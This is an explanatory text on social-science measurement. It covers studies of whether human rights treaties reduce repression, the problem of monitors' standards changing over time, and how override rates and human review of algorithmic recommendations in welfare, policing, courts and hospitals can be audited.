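In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) extended the comparison to six core United Nations treaties, using data on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They expected ratification to have no effect on repression or to make it worse. They also expected governments to behave better where more of their citizens belonged to international non-governmental organizations, such as human rights groups.

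They scored each country in each year for political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and political murder. The scores came mainly from the State Department's reports, and otherwise from those of Amnesty International, a human rights organization. Although the researchers call the outcome repression, a higher score means better conduct:

- 5: political imprisonment and torture are rare, and political murder is extremely rare.
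- 4: the government imprisons some people for nonviolent politics, but torture is exceptional.
- 3: political imprisonment is extensive, and political murder may be common.
- 2: these practices affect a large part of the population, and disappearances are common.
- 1: terror reaches the whole population.

Their basic model was:

Score this year = *a* + *b*₁(score last year) + *b*₂(treaties ratified) + *b*₃(civil society links) + *b*₄ ln(income per person) + *b*₅ ln(trade) + *b*₆(democracy) + *b*₇ ln(population) + *e*

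The equation includes last year's score because repressive governments usually stay repressive. The treaty term is the number of the six treaties a country has ratified. Civil society links are the number of international non-governmental organizations with members in the country. Trade is measured relative to the size of the economy, and democracy on a scale from −10 to 10. The model includes the other controls because earlier research had linked poverty and large populations to repression. The term *e* covers everything the model leaves out.

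The scores are ranks, so a move from 1 to 2 need not be as large as a move from 4 to 5. The researchers therefore used an ordered probit model, which adds up the terms on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cut points at which a country passes from one level to the next. The coefficients are distances on that scale, not fractions of a level.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
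| Score last year | 1.46 | 0.063 |
| Treaties ratified (each) | −0.069 | 0.02 |
| Civil society links (each organization) | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Income per person (log) | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Trade (log) | 0.02 | 0.072 |
| Democracy (each point) | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Population (log) | −0.27 | 0.047 |

Countries that had ratified more treaties had worse scores, even after controlling for the other terms in the model. Ratifying all six is associated with a score about 0.41 lower on the hidden scale. Offsetting that would take links to between 1,200 and 1,700 more organizations, and the average country had links to 495.

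Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also converted the estimates into probabilities. For a democracy with otherwise average characteristics and typical civil society links, the chance of a score of 3 rises from 18 per cent with no treaties to 30 per cent with all six, and the chance of a score of 5 falls from 15 to 7 per cent. When they replaced the treaty count with the number of years since a country ratified each treaty, all six coefficients were negative, although the one for the racial discrimination convention was too small to distinguish from zero.

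The researchers argue that ratifying demands little of a government and makes it look respectable, so it may face less outside pressure afterwards. Campaigners can still use the treaty's standards against a government that never meant to keep them, which would explain why countries with more civil society links have better scores. The statistics fit this account but do not establish it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop repression that was already getting worse. Similarly, a government that is becoming more tolerant may let its citizens join more international organizations, and its tolerance would then explain both the links and the better score.

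### Different effects in different countries

An average across 153 countries can hide an improvement in some of them. In her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that treaties work mainly by giving citizens something to demand from their own government. Citizens of stable democracies have little reason to organize because they already have most of these rights, while those in stable autocracies have good reason to organize but little chance of success. She therefore expected treaties to help most in countries in political transition, and concluded that they did.

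Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found the pattern for treaties "astonishingly consistent" across democracies and autocracies. But they calculated both sets of probabilities from the basic model, which has a single treaty coefficient for all countries. In that model, the estimated effect of treaties must have the same direction everywhere, even if treaties actually help in one kind of country and do harm in another. Testing Simmons's claim would require a separate treaty coefficient for each kind of political system.

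Simmons also used some outcomes that do not depend on a monitor's judgement of how repressive a government is, such as the ratio of girls to boys in elementary schools and the number of children immunized. School enrolment can be counted in much the same way every year, but it does not measure what happens in police stations. She added case studies, including two on efforts to stop torture in Chile and Israel, to check whether people had used the treaties as her theory predicted. She calls the combined evidence "pretty compelling", though no single measure or case is conclusive.

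### Which governments ratify

As with environmental certification, selection could bias the comparison between countries that ratify and countries that do not, in either direction.

Governments that already respect rights can ratify easily because they have little to change, which would make treaties look effective even if they did nothing. But governments with bad records may have more need of the respectability that ratifying brings. Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty, on discrimination against women, in 1982, when the government was reportedly imprisoning and killing political opponents on a large scale. It had ratified all six core treaties by 1992, and violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. If many ratifiers were like Guatemala, treaties with no effect would look harmful. Simmons found that governments are also more likely to ratify when their neighbours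 have done so, which may have little to do with how they treat prisoners.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tried to address selection by predicting each country's score from its treaties, income and other characteristics in earlier years, and got much the same results. This makes it less likely that a bad year caused a government to ratify in that same year. It does not rule out that governments ratify because they expect trouble, or that some lasting feature of a country leads to both ratification and repression.

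A better comparison would pair each ratifying country with one that had a similar record, income and political system but did not ratify. Researchers can also estimate how likely each country was to ratify and include that estimate in the analysis, much as Westphal and Zajac did for companies that adopted buyback plans. Both approaches depend on having measured what leads governments to ratify. Several political scientists, including Daniel Hill in 2010 and Yonatan Lupu in 2013, have worked on the selection problem. But even perfect matching would not correct a repression score whose meaning changed over the years.

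### A yardstick that became stricter

In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that governments' conduct had improved, but that monitors had become more demanding, which changed the meaning of the scores. Scores based on the annual reports suggest that governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as in the late 1970s. Fariss gave three reasons for his argument.

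First, monitors have come to look harder for abuse. The torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 329 words for 1981 to 562 for 1991 and 3,669 for 2001. CIRI, a widely used dataset, codes torture in Guatemala as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have increased in the 1990s, or the report for 2001 may have included many more of the cases that occurred.

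Monitors also look in more places, because there are more local organizations to pass on what they find. Monitors now classify more acts as abuse, too. Amnesty International first campaigned for political prisoners, and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been making opponents disappear there for years. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading treatment could count as torture in future.

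A stricter standard can reverse the apparent effect of a treaty. Suppose there are ten countries, and true respect for rights runs from 0 to 10. Countries that have not ratified the treaty are always at 5, and those that have are always at 6. In 1985 monitors score countries accurately. By 2005 they have become stricter and score every country 3 points below its true level.

| Year and status | Countries | True respect | Monitors' score |
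|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1985, not ratified | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1985, ratified | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2005, not ratified | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2005, ratified | 8 | 6 | 3 |

A researcher who pools both years gets an average score of 3.6 for the countries that had ratified and 4.4 for the others, so ratification seems to lower respect by 0.8 points when it actually raises it by 1. This happens because most of the ratified cases come from 2005, when scoring was stricter. The six countries that ratified between 1985 and 2005 all improved, but their scores fell from 5 to 3. Comparing countries only within the same year gives the right answer, because the stricter standard lowers every 2005 score equally.

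When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years in their model, the treaty coefficient shrank from −0.069 to −0.034, with a standard error of 0.024, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for civil society links remained positive. This version also left out the previous year's score, so the two treaty coefficients are not perfectly comparable. Still, stricter scoring over time would produce this change, which makes the link between treaties and worse conduct look fragile. The result does not show that treaties help, since the estimate is still slightly negative.

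They had also considered whether monitors write more about countries that have just ratified. For 15 countries that had joined the torture convention, they compared the State Department's reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. They found no systematic increase in the number of words about torture or in the level of detail. This is some evidence against a burst of attention after ratification, but it cannot rule out Fariss's explanation. He argues that the standard rose over several decades for every country, whether or not it had ratified, and such a slow change would be hard to notice in six years.

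### Estimating conduct and strictness together

Fariss adapted a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners cannot observe a pupil's ability directly, so they estimate it from answers to questions of varying difficulty. If marking becomes stricter over the years, equally able pupils get lower marks. Examiners can correct for this if they have some questions they have always marked the same way.

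In Fariss's model, a country's true respect for rights in a given year takes the place of the pupil's ability. It is a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, so Fariss estimated it from 13 recorded measures. Eight were scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department, or on Amnesty's other publications. The other five recorded whether a government had committed genocide, mass killing or political executions.

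He assumed that the standard for recording killings stayed the same over time. Researchers correct these records when a truth commission or a historian uncovers something new, whereas nobody revises the State Department's report for 1981. Large massacres are also easier to identify than torture in a cell.

For each record, the model estimates cut points on the hidden scale of respect, such as the point at which monitors stop describing torture as frequent. Fariss estimated one version in which all the cut points stay fixed over time, as earlier researchers had implicitly assumed. In a second version, the cut points for the report-based scores can change from year to year, while those for the killing records stay fixed. If countries with similar records of killing get steadily worse scores in the annual reports, the second version attributes the decline to a stricter standard.

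Average respect hardly changed over time when the cut points were fixed, but when they could move, it fell until the late 1970s and then rose. The model with moving cut points also predicted the original records better, particularly those of killings, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. Scores for political imprisonment showed no sign of a changing standard, which makes sense because Amnesty had worked on it from the beginning.

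Fariss then used each set of estimates to compare countries that had ratified the torture convention with those that had not, controlling for democracy, income, population and each country's previous respect for rights. Countries that had ratified it had lower respect for rights under the fixed standard, as in the earlier studies, but higher respect under the moving standard.

The difference between the two coefficients was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), but the evidence for a benefit is weaker, because the positive coefficient missed the usual 5 per cent threshold (p < 0.098). Fariss did not claim to have shown cause and effect. He wrote that governments that protect rights might be more likely to ratify, that the treaty might improve conduct, or both. Ratifications and his estimates of respect for rights also rose over the same decades, so part of the positive association may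 be coincidental.

In a later article, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), he extended the argument to human rights treaties more generally.

### The dispute over the trend

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the improvement came from the records of mass killing. Cingranelli co-created the CIRI dataset, so he knows the report-based scores well and also has a stake in them. When he and Filippov replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and reran Fariss's model, they got the same upward trend.

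This objection is serious but less surprising than it sounds. When a model lets the standard for a score move freely each year, that score adds little information about the worldwide trend. If every country's torture score gets worse, the model can fit the whole change as stricter monitoring. The estimated trend then has to come from records with a fixed standard, here the records of killings, which Fariss had designed the model to use as its baseline.

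The dispute is therefore about whether a decline in mass killing is good evidence of a decline in torture. It might be, if governments that stop massacring people also become less abusive in general. But a government could also give up massacres, which attract foreign attention, and go on beating prisoners. Fariss's model puts both kinds of abuse on a single scale, so its estimates would tend to reflect that pattern as progress combined with stricter reporting. The model's better fit to the data cannot show which explanation is right, because the two sets of records would diverge both if reporting standards became stricter and if killing fell while torture continued.

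When Cingranelli and Filippov changed the assumptions so that all the records could have a similar influence on the estimates, they found no improvement. That does not show that the standard stayed the same, because if monitors became stricter, giving their scores more influence would bring back the old bias.

In the appendix to a reply published in 2019, Fariss wrote that the critique contained many factual errors and offered little evidence that the standard had not changed. The evidence that monitors became more demanding seems strong, since it comes from the content of the reports and court decisions as well as the model. How much torture declined is much less certain. The sign of the treaty effect is also uncertain, to the extent that it depends on the trend.

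### Scoring compliance over many years

Anyone who scores organizations from inspection reports, incident logs or news coverage could have the same problem. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had two people code the reports for 1994 to 1999, and the coders agreed about 90 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that they read the reports the same way, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote the reports had started looking for different things. Fariss thought the coding was reliable but objected to treating a measure of reported abuse as a measure of abuse.

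Scores from a single year are safer to compare, provided that the monitors examined every organization equally hard. For comparisons over time, it helps if monitors record the effort behind each report, such as the number of sites visited and people interviewed. An auditor can then check whether reported violations rose because monitors made more visits. Researchers can also look for an outcome that people have counted the same way throughout, but it has to measure the conduct in question. Killings are therefore a doubtful guide to torture, as the number of lawsuits against a company would be to how well it follows its own safety rules.

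The benefits office could create this problem too. If its auditor counted ticked boxes last year but checked the case files this year, the implementation rate would fall from 98 to 60 per cent even though the caseworkers had changed nothing. The auditor can avoid mistaking this for a real decline by calculating the rate both ways for the same month before dropping the old definition. Treaty researchers can rarely make that comparison, because reports from 1981 on a country such as Guatemala were not also written to the standards of 2001.

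## What does an override rate reveal, and what does it hide?

An office that uses software to recommend decisions usually stores both the recommendation and the final decision. An auditor can therefore calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, without watching anyone work or planting test cases. However, the rate includes both overrides that correct an error and overrides that introduce one.

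### How the rate breaks down

The override rate, *r*, depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns.
- *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns.

A fraction *e* of all recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer overturns *d* of those, which gives *e* × *d*. The other 1 − *e* are correct, and the reviewer overturns *f* of those, which gives (1 − *e*) × *f*. Adding the two gives the rate:

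*r* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer overturns 50 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. A careless reviewer also overturns 50, but picks them at random without reading the files, so on average 5 of them are wrong and 45 are correct.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | No review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
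| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Errors introduced | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Errors remaining | 50 | 140 | 100 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but applicants would be better off with no review than with the careless one.

The share of final decisions that are wrong is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which simplifies to *e* + *r* − 2*ed*. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides correct an error. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An office that considers wrongly refusing housing support worse than wrongly paying it would have to give wrongful refusals more weight.

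The override rate does set an upper limit on *d*, because reviewers can correct at most one error per override. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers override 1 per cent, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. A low rate is therefore strong evidence of poor review when someone has independently shown that the software is often wrong.

### Rates from job centres, police and courts

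From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the computer's choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research found a higher rate, but still below 4 per cent.

Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. These reasons for not overriding the system had little to do with its accuracy. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent thought the system should change. The low override rate is clearly not a sign of enthusiasm, though a job centre could dislike the system and still think most of its profiles were right.

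The Polish override rate also leaves out disagreements that clerks settled before the profile appeared, as some of Riley's pretrial officers did in Virginia. The clerks interviewed each person and matched the answers to fixed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. Some clerks chose options to influence the result. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to match what the person expected, while many others treated the computer's decision as final.

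Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the software's risk level in 95 per cent of cases. The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials gave about the same figure a decade later, though it is unclear whether that figure came from a new count.

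Officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. Their overrides, in 5 per cent of cases, are therefore all increases and give no information about women whose risk the software overestimated. Elsewhere in its audit, Eticas writes that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is a claim about officers rather than cases. An override rate of 5 per cent of cases could mean that every officer overrides occasionally, or that a few do so often and the rest never.

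Later attacks on women whom the software rated at low risk do not give its error rate, because some women in any low-risk group will be attacked even if the ratings are correct. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk, reported further harm. In 55 of 98 killings covered by a judicial review, the software had rated the woman at one of these two levels.

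Most women also receive a low rating. The bottom two levels contained 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 and 56 per cent of the reviewed killings. The figures cover different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the score carried some information. To find out how many times officers failed to correct a score, an auditor would have to read the files and establish what the officers knew at the time.

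Judges in Virginia rejected recommendations far more often. In 2002, the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. Defendants with low scores received a recommendation for diversion, meaning probation or a shorter term in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed 44 per cent of these recommendations, an override rate of 56 per cent. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, cites their work when giving override rates of 57 per cent for recommendations of diversion and 27 per cent for recommendations against it.

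These rates leave out defendants who never received a score, about 30 per cent of those who appeared eligible. Some were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data. But courts also skipped some assessments, and were more likely to do so when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

Judges can override a score often and still be influenced by it. Defendants just below the cutoff for diversion received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those just above it. Judges may also reach the recommended decision on their own. They diverted 27 per cent of defendants against the recommendation, so they would probably have diverted some of the 44 per cent without any score.

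Some overrides also reflected a different goal rather than a different prediction. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times added nine. Judges often treated young defendants leniently despite their high scores, because courts have long regarded the young as less to blame. Some of this leniency will look like error if an auditor counts a decision as wrong whenever the defendant reoffends, but an auditor who accepts the courts' view of blame may disagree. The values of *e*, *d* and *f* all depend on how the auditor defines a wrong decision.

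### Drug alerts that doctors usually override

Hospital software checks each prescription and warns the doctor if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46 and 96 per cent.

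These rates are not comparable with the Polish and Spanish ones, because they count only prescriptions that triggered an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the software generated 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders, or about 10.5 alerts per 100 orders. If doctors overrode 90 per cent of such alerts, they would be going against the software in only about 9 per cent of all orders.

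In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses also read patients' records and judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. The figures below come from a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient care between 2009 and 2011, as Poly and colleagues report them.

| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---:|---:|
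| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but these raters judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate. A hospital that tried to reduce its override rate for all alerts would pressure doctors to accept many poor allergy alerts.

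How many overrides count as justified also depends on who sets the standard and which cases they examine. In the same study, doctors overrode 60 per cent of drug interaction alerts, and the raters approved 12 per cent of those overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered the same three years and found a similar override rate, about 60 per cent, but its raters approved 68 per cent of the overrides they examined. Those overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and the software had already screened out many unimportant warnings, so the two results need not conflict.

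Checking only overrides misses bad recommendations that people accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covered 200 overridden alerts and 182 accepted ones, and only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the accepted alerts, the other 154 accepted alerts, or 85 per cent, were irrelevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of irrelevant alerts is probably higher than the average for all alerts.

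A high override rate can come from inattention too. In the two hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95 per cent of all alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss true warnings. An inattentive reviewer tends to do whatever takes the least effort, which meant accepting the profile in a Polish job centre and often means dismissing the alert in a hospital.

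### What else an auditor can count

Most systems can record how long a case was open before the reviewer decided it. This measure is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short. If an application takes at least four minutes to read, a caseworker who decides it in 20 seconds has not read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because the caseworker may not be reading the open file. The auditor should look at individual times as well as the average, because an average of ten minutes could come from ten minutes on every case, or from 20 minutes on half the cases and almost nothing on the rest.

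**Direction.** An overall override rate can hide a difference between the rates for each kind of recommendation. If half of Virginia's recommendations had been for diversion, the overall rate would have been 42 per cent, even though the separate rates were 57 and 27 per cent. Separate rates can reveal a strong preference, as with the US immigration officers in Hausman's study, who often overrode recommendations to release people but almost never overrode recommendations to detain them. The rates do not explain the preference, which may arise because the software makes more errors in one direction or because reviewers expect more blame for one kind of mistake.

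If one caseworker overrides 10 per cent of recommendations and a colleague overrides none, at least one of them may be reviewing badly, but they may also be seeing different cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Rheumatologists overrode 57 per cent of these alerts and emergency staff 4 per cent. But clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and about 4 per cent of the rest. A department that treats many long-term users would probably have a high override rate regardless of how its clinicians review alerts.

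Assigning cases at random removes this problem, but override rates still vary by chance. A caseworker who overrides 3 per cent of recommendations in the long run has about a 5 per cent probability of overriding none in a given 100 cases (0.97¹⁰⁰). If 20 such caseworkers each handle 100 cases, an auditor should expect about one of them to have no overrides.

A good written reason for an override can show that the reviewer had information the software lacked, but reviewers often give no reason. In the Saudi hospitals, staff gave none for 37.7 per cent of overrides. Virginia's judges had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the state's sentencing guidelines. The risk score added diversion to the permitted sentences without removing the ordinary ones, so a judge could reject diversion and choose an ordinary sentence without explanation. Polish clerks, by contrast, had to justify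 a decision only when they disagreed with the computer. That rule gives auditors written reasons, but it also discourages disagreement.

The reason a doctor gives for an override may also be a promise to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88 per cent of the 742 overrides, the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". An auditor can check the patient's record for a second measurement, but a conversation may not be recorded.

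A successful appeal is fairly good evidence that the decision was wrong, but a poor basis for estimating how many other decisions were. For example, if applicants to a hypothetical office A seldom know how to appeal, while office B helps its applicants do so, B could have more decisions reversed even if both offices make errors at the same rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
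| Wrong refusals | 100 | 20 |
| Appeals | 10 | 100 |
| Reversals | 8 | 15 |
| Reversals as a share of refusals | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 80% | 15% |

Office A makes five times as many errors as office B but has about half as many reversals. Dividing reversals by appeals ranks the offices correctly here, but it gives office A a rate of 80 per cent when its true error rate is 10 per cent, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If none of office A's applicants appealed, it would have no reversals.

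Appeals also reveal few errors in the claimant's favour, since few people appeal against a payment they should not have received. In Poland, according to AlgorithmWatch, the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision, so a lack of reversals would not have shown that the decisions were correct. An auditor can get a better estimate of the error rate by asking the appeal body to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

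### Accurate software or passive reviewers

In the benefits office, caseworkers overrode 30 of 1,000 recommendations, which could reflect accurate software or passive caseworkers. The most direct way to find out which is to have experts decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The sample has to include recommendations that caseworkers accepted. Experts have already found that 18 of the 30 overrides corrected an error and 12 introduced one. Suppose they now examine 400 of the 970 accepted recommendations and find that 5 were wrong, or 1.25 per cent. That implies about 12 undetected errors among the 970. The auditor can then estimate every term in the formula:

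- *e* = (18 + 12) ÷ 1,000 = 3 per cent
- *d* = 18 ÷ 30 = 60 per cent
- *f* = 12 ÷ 970 = 1.2 per cent

On these figures, the software makes few errors and the caseworkers catch most of them. But the estimate of *d* is imprecise because the sample contains only 5 errors. Caseworkers could plausibly have missed anywhere from 4 to 28, which puts *d* between about 40 and 80 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the range, and seeded cases would provide a separate estimate of *d*.

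Changes in workload can provide further evidence. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic scores when the COVID-19 pandemic increased their work. If overrides fall while the software and the mix of cases stay the same, officers are probably accepting scores they would have questioned with more time. The pandemic may also have changed the kinds of cases that reached the police, so an auditor would have to compare similar cases from before and after it began.

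An experiment can avoid that problem by changing the recommendation while keeping the case the same. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for the same application. The benefits office could similarly take borderline claims for which two versions of its software give different recommendations, and randomly choose which one each caseworker sees. If final decisions followed the recommendation shown, the caseworkers would be adding little judgement of their own, even if their override rate seemed reasonable.

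## Does human review change what an algorithm recommends?

Researchers answer this question with two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first, between people with an algorithm and people without one, measures what the algorithm adds. The second, between an algorithm with human reviewers and the same algorithm deciding alone, measures what the reviewers add.

Answers to this question can differ widely, as data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they have had a risk score to help them since August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared reports involving a Black child with all other reports. It also calculated which reports the county would have investigated if it had chosen those with the highest scores and kept its overall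 investigation rate the same.

| Who decides | Black child involved | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The first two rows compare workers with and without the tool, and suggest the tool left the gap unchanged. The last two compare the tool with and without reviewers, and suggest the reviewers narrowed it. Both are true of the same workers in the same months. The gap does not show which decisions were right, and the last row describes a system the county never ran.

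Algorithms also differ in how much they show people. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes four arrangements: people decide with no algorithm, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a recommendation, or the algorithm decides alone. "This defendant is at moderate risk of missing court" is a prediction, while "release this defendant" is a recommendation. Someone has to choose the risk level at which the recommendation changes, and two counties could choose different levels while using identical predictions. If a study introduces predictions and recommendations at the same time, researchers cannot tell which of them changed people's decisions.

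### A test for nominal review

Human review exists in name only if the reviewer approves whatever the algorithm recommends. A researcher can test for this by changing the recommendation on the same case and checking whether the final decision changes too, as in the college admissions experiment.

If the benefits office reversed the software's recommendations on 100 applications and 95 of the final decisions changed too, the recommendations would in effect determine the outcomes. If only 5 changed, the caseworkers would mostly be deciding for themselves. A result in between is harder to interpret, because a sensible caseworker gives some weight to software that is usually right.

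A researcher can also compare cases that have the same recommendation but different facts. If caseworkers treat strong and weak applications alike whenever the software recommends refusal, their review adds nothing. If they treat them differently, they are using information other than the recommendation. This second test cannot show that caseworkers noticed an error in the software, because those who never looked at the recommendation would also pass.

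Few organizations would let a researcher falsify recommendations in real cases, so most of the evidence comes from accidents and policy changes that had a similar effect.

### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, the accident was a software fault. The tool has two models that use a family's records to score risk from 1 to 20. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the family again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child scores at least 18 for removal, the tool also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

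For some time after the launch, the software wrongly read certain records as zero. A family with a long history could appear to have none, so the tool would show too low a score. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared correctly and incorrectly scored reports for which workers had seen similar scores. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had simply followed the tool, the two rates would have been equal.

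Workers also declined to investigate some flagged reports, even though this required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They showed less sign of resisting scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, they investigated reports with such scores less often than correctly scored ones, but not elsewhere on the scale.

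This comparison held the displayed score roughly constant while the facts varied, so it shows that workers used other information, but not that they spotted the fault. Workers could see the correct records and had heard from the caller, so a worker who relied on those and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern.

The score still had some influence. In the 2022 paper, the share investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among reports that met the condition for a flag, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the others. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, before the tool arrived, so a longer-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

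The 2022 paper also came closer to the first test. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports that should have had the same score to see whether it mattered when the tool showed the wrong one. Their regression controlled for the worker, the month and the type of allegation.

When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would investigate were about 70 per cent higher than for similar reports with correct scores. A low score can hardly have caused this. More likely, the fault was not random and affected families with particular kinds of records, who may have been at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. Investigators also offered these families services, or reopened their cases, more often. The evidence still shows that workers did not follow low scores blindly, but researchers cannot use it to calculate how much a wrong score influenced them.

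By contrast, a wrong flag, together with the inflated score that produced it, was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of investigation, equivalent to a rise from a 50 per cent chance to about 71 per cent. The estimate is based on only 41 wrongly flagged reports and was not statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). The researchers treat it as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong.

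Both papers can be right about flags. Workers may have investigated wrongly flagged reports less often than correctly flagged ones, as the first paper found, but more often than similar reports with no flag. The two papers' figures should not be combined, however, because the samples differ. The overall investigation rate after the launch was about 45 per cent in the first paper and 57 per cent in the second.

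### Either side of a cutoff

A rule with a cutoff can provide a cleaner test than a fault. A regression discontinuity design, a type of natural experiment, compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it, such as claims of 495 and 505 euros under a rule that starts at 500. A jump in decisions at the cutoff is probably due to the rule, unless something else relevant changes at the same point or officials adjust scores to get cases onto the side they prefer. The method does not measure the rule's effect on cases far from the cutoff.

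Albright used this design to study bail in Kentucky. Soon after an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge and described the case, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Officers could also report a risk level for missing court or being arrested again. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points:

- 0 to 5 points meant low risk.
- 6 to 13 points meant moderate risk.
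- 14 points or more meant high risk.

Judges heard each defendant's risk level but not the point score behind it. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, but the law now recommended lenient bail for a defendant with 13 points and not for one with 14. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

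Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The law also changed policing, so she excluded offences for which it required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Otherwise the mix of defendants might have changed at the same time as the recommendations.

After the law took effect, defendants just below the 14-point cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. This gap cannot be attributed entirely to the recommendation, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the cutoff, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumps from around 40 to 60 per cent.

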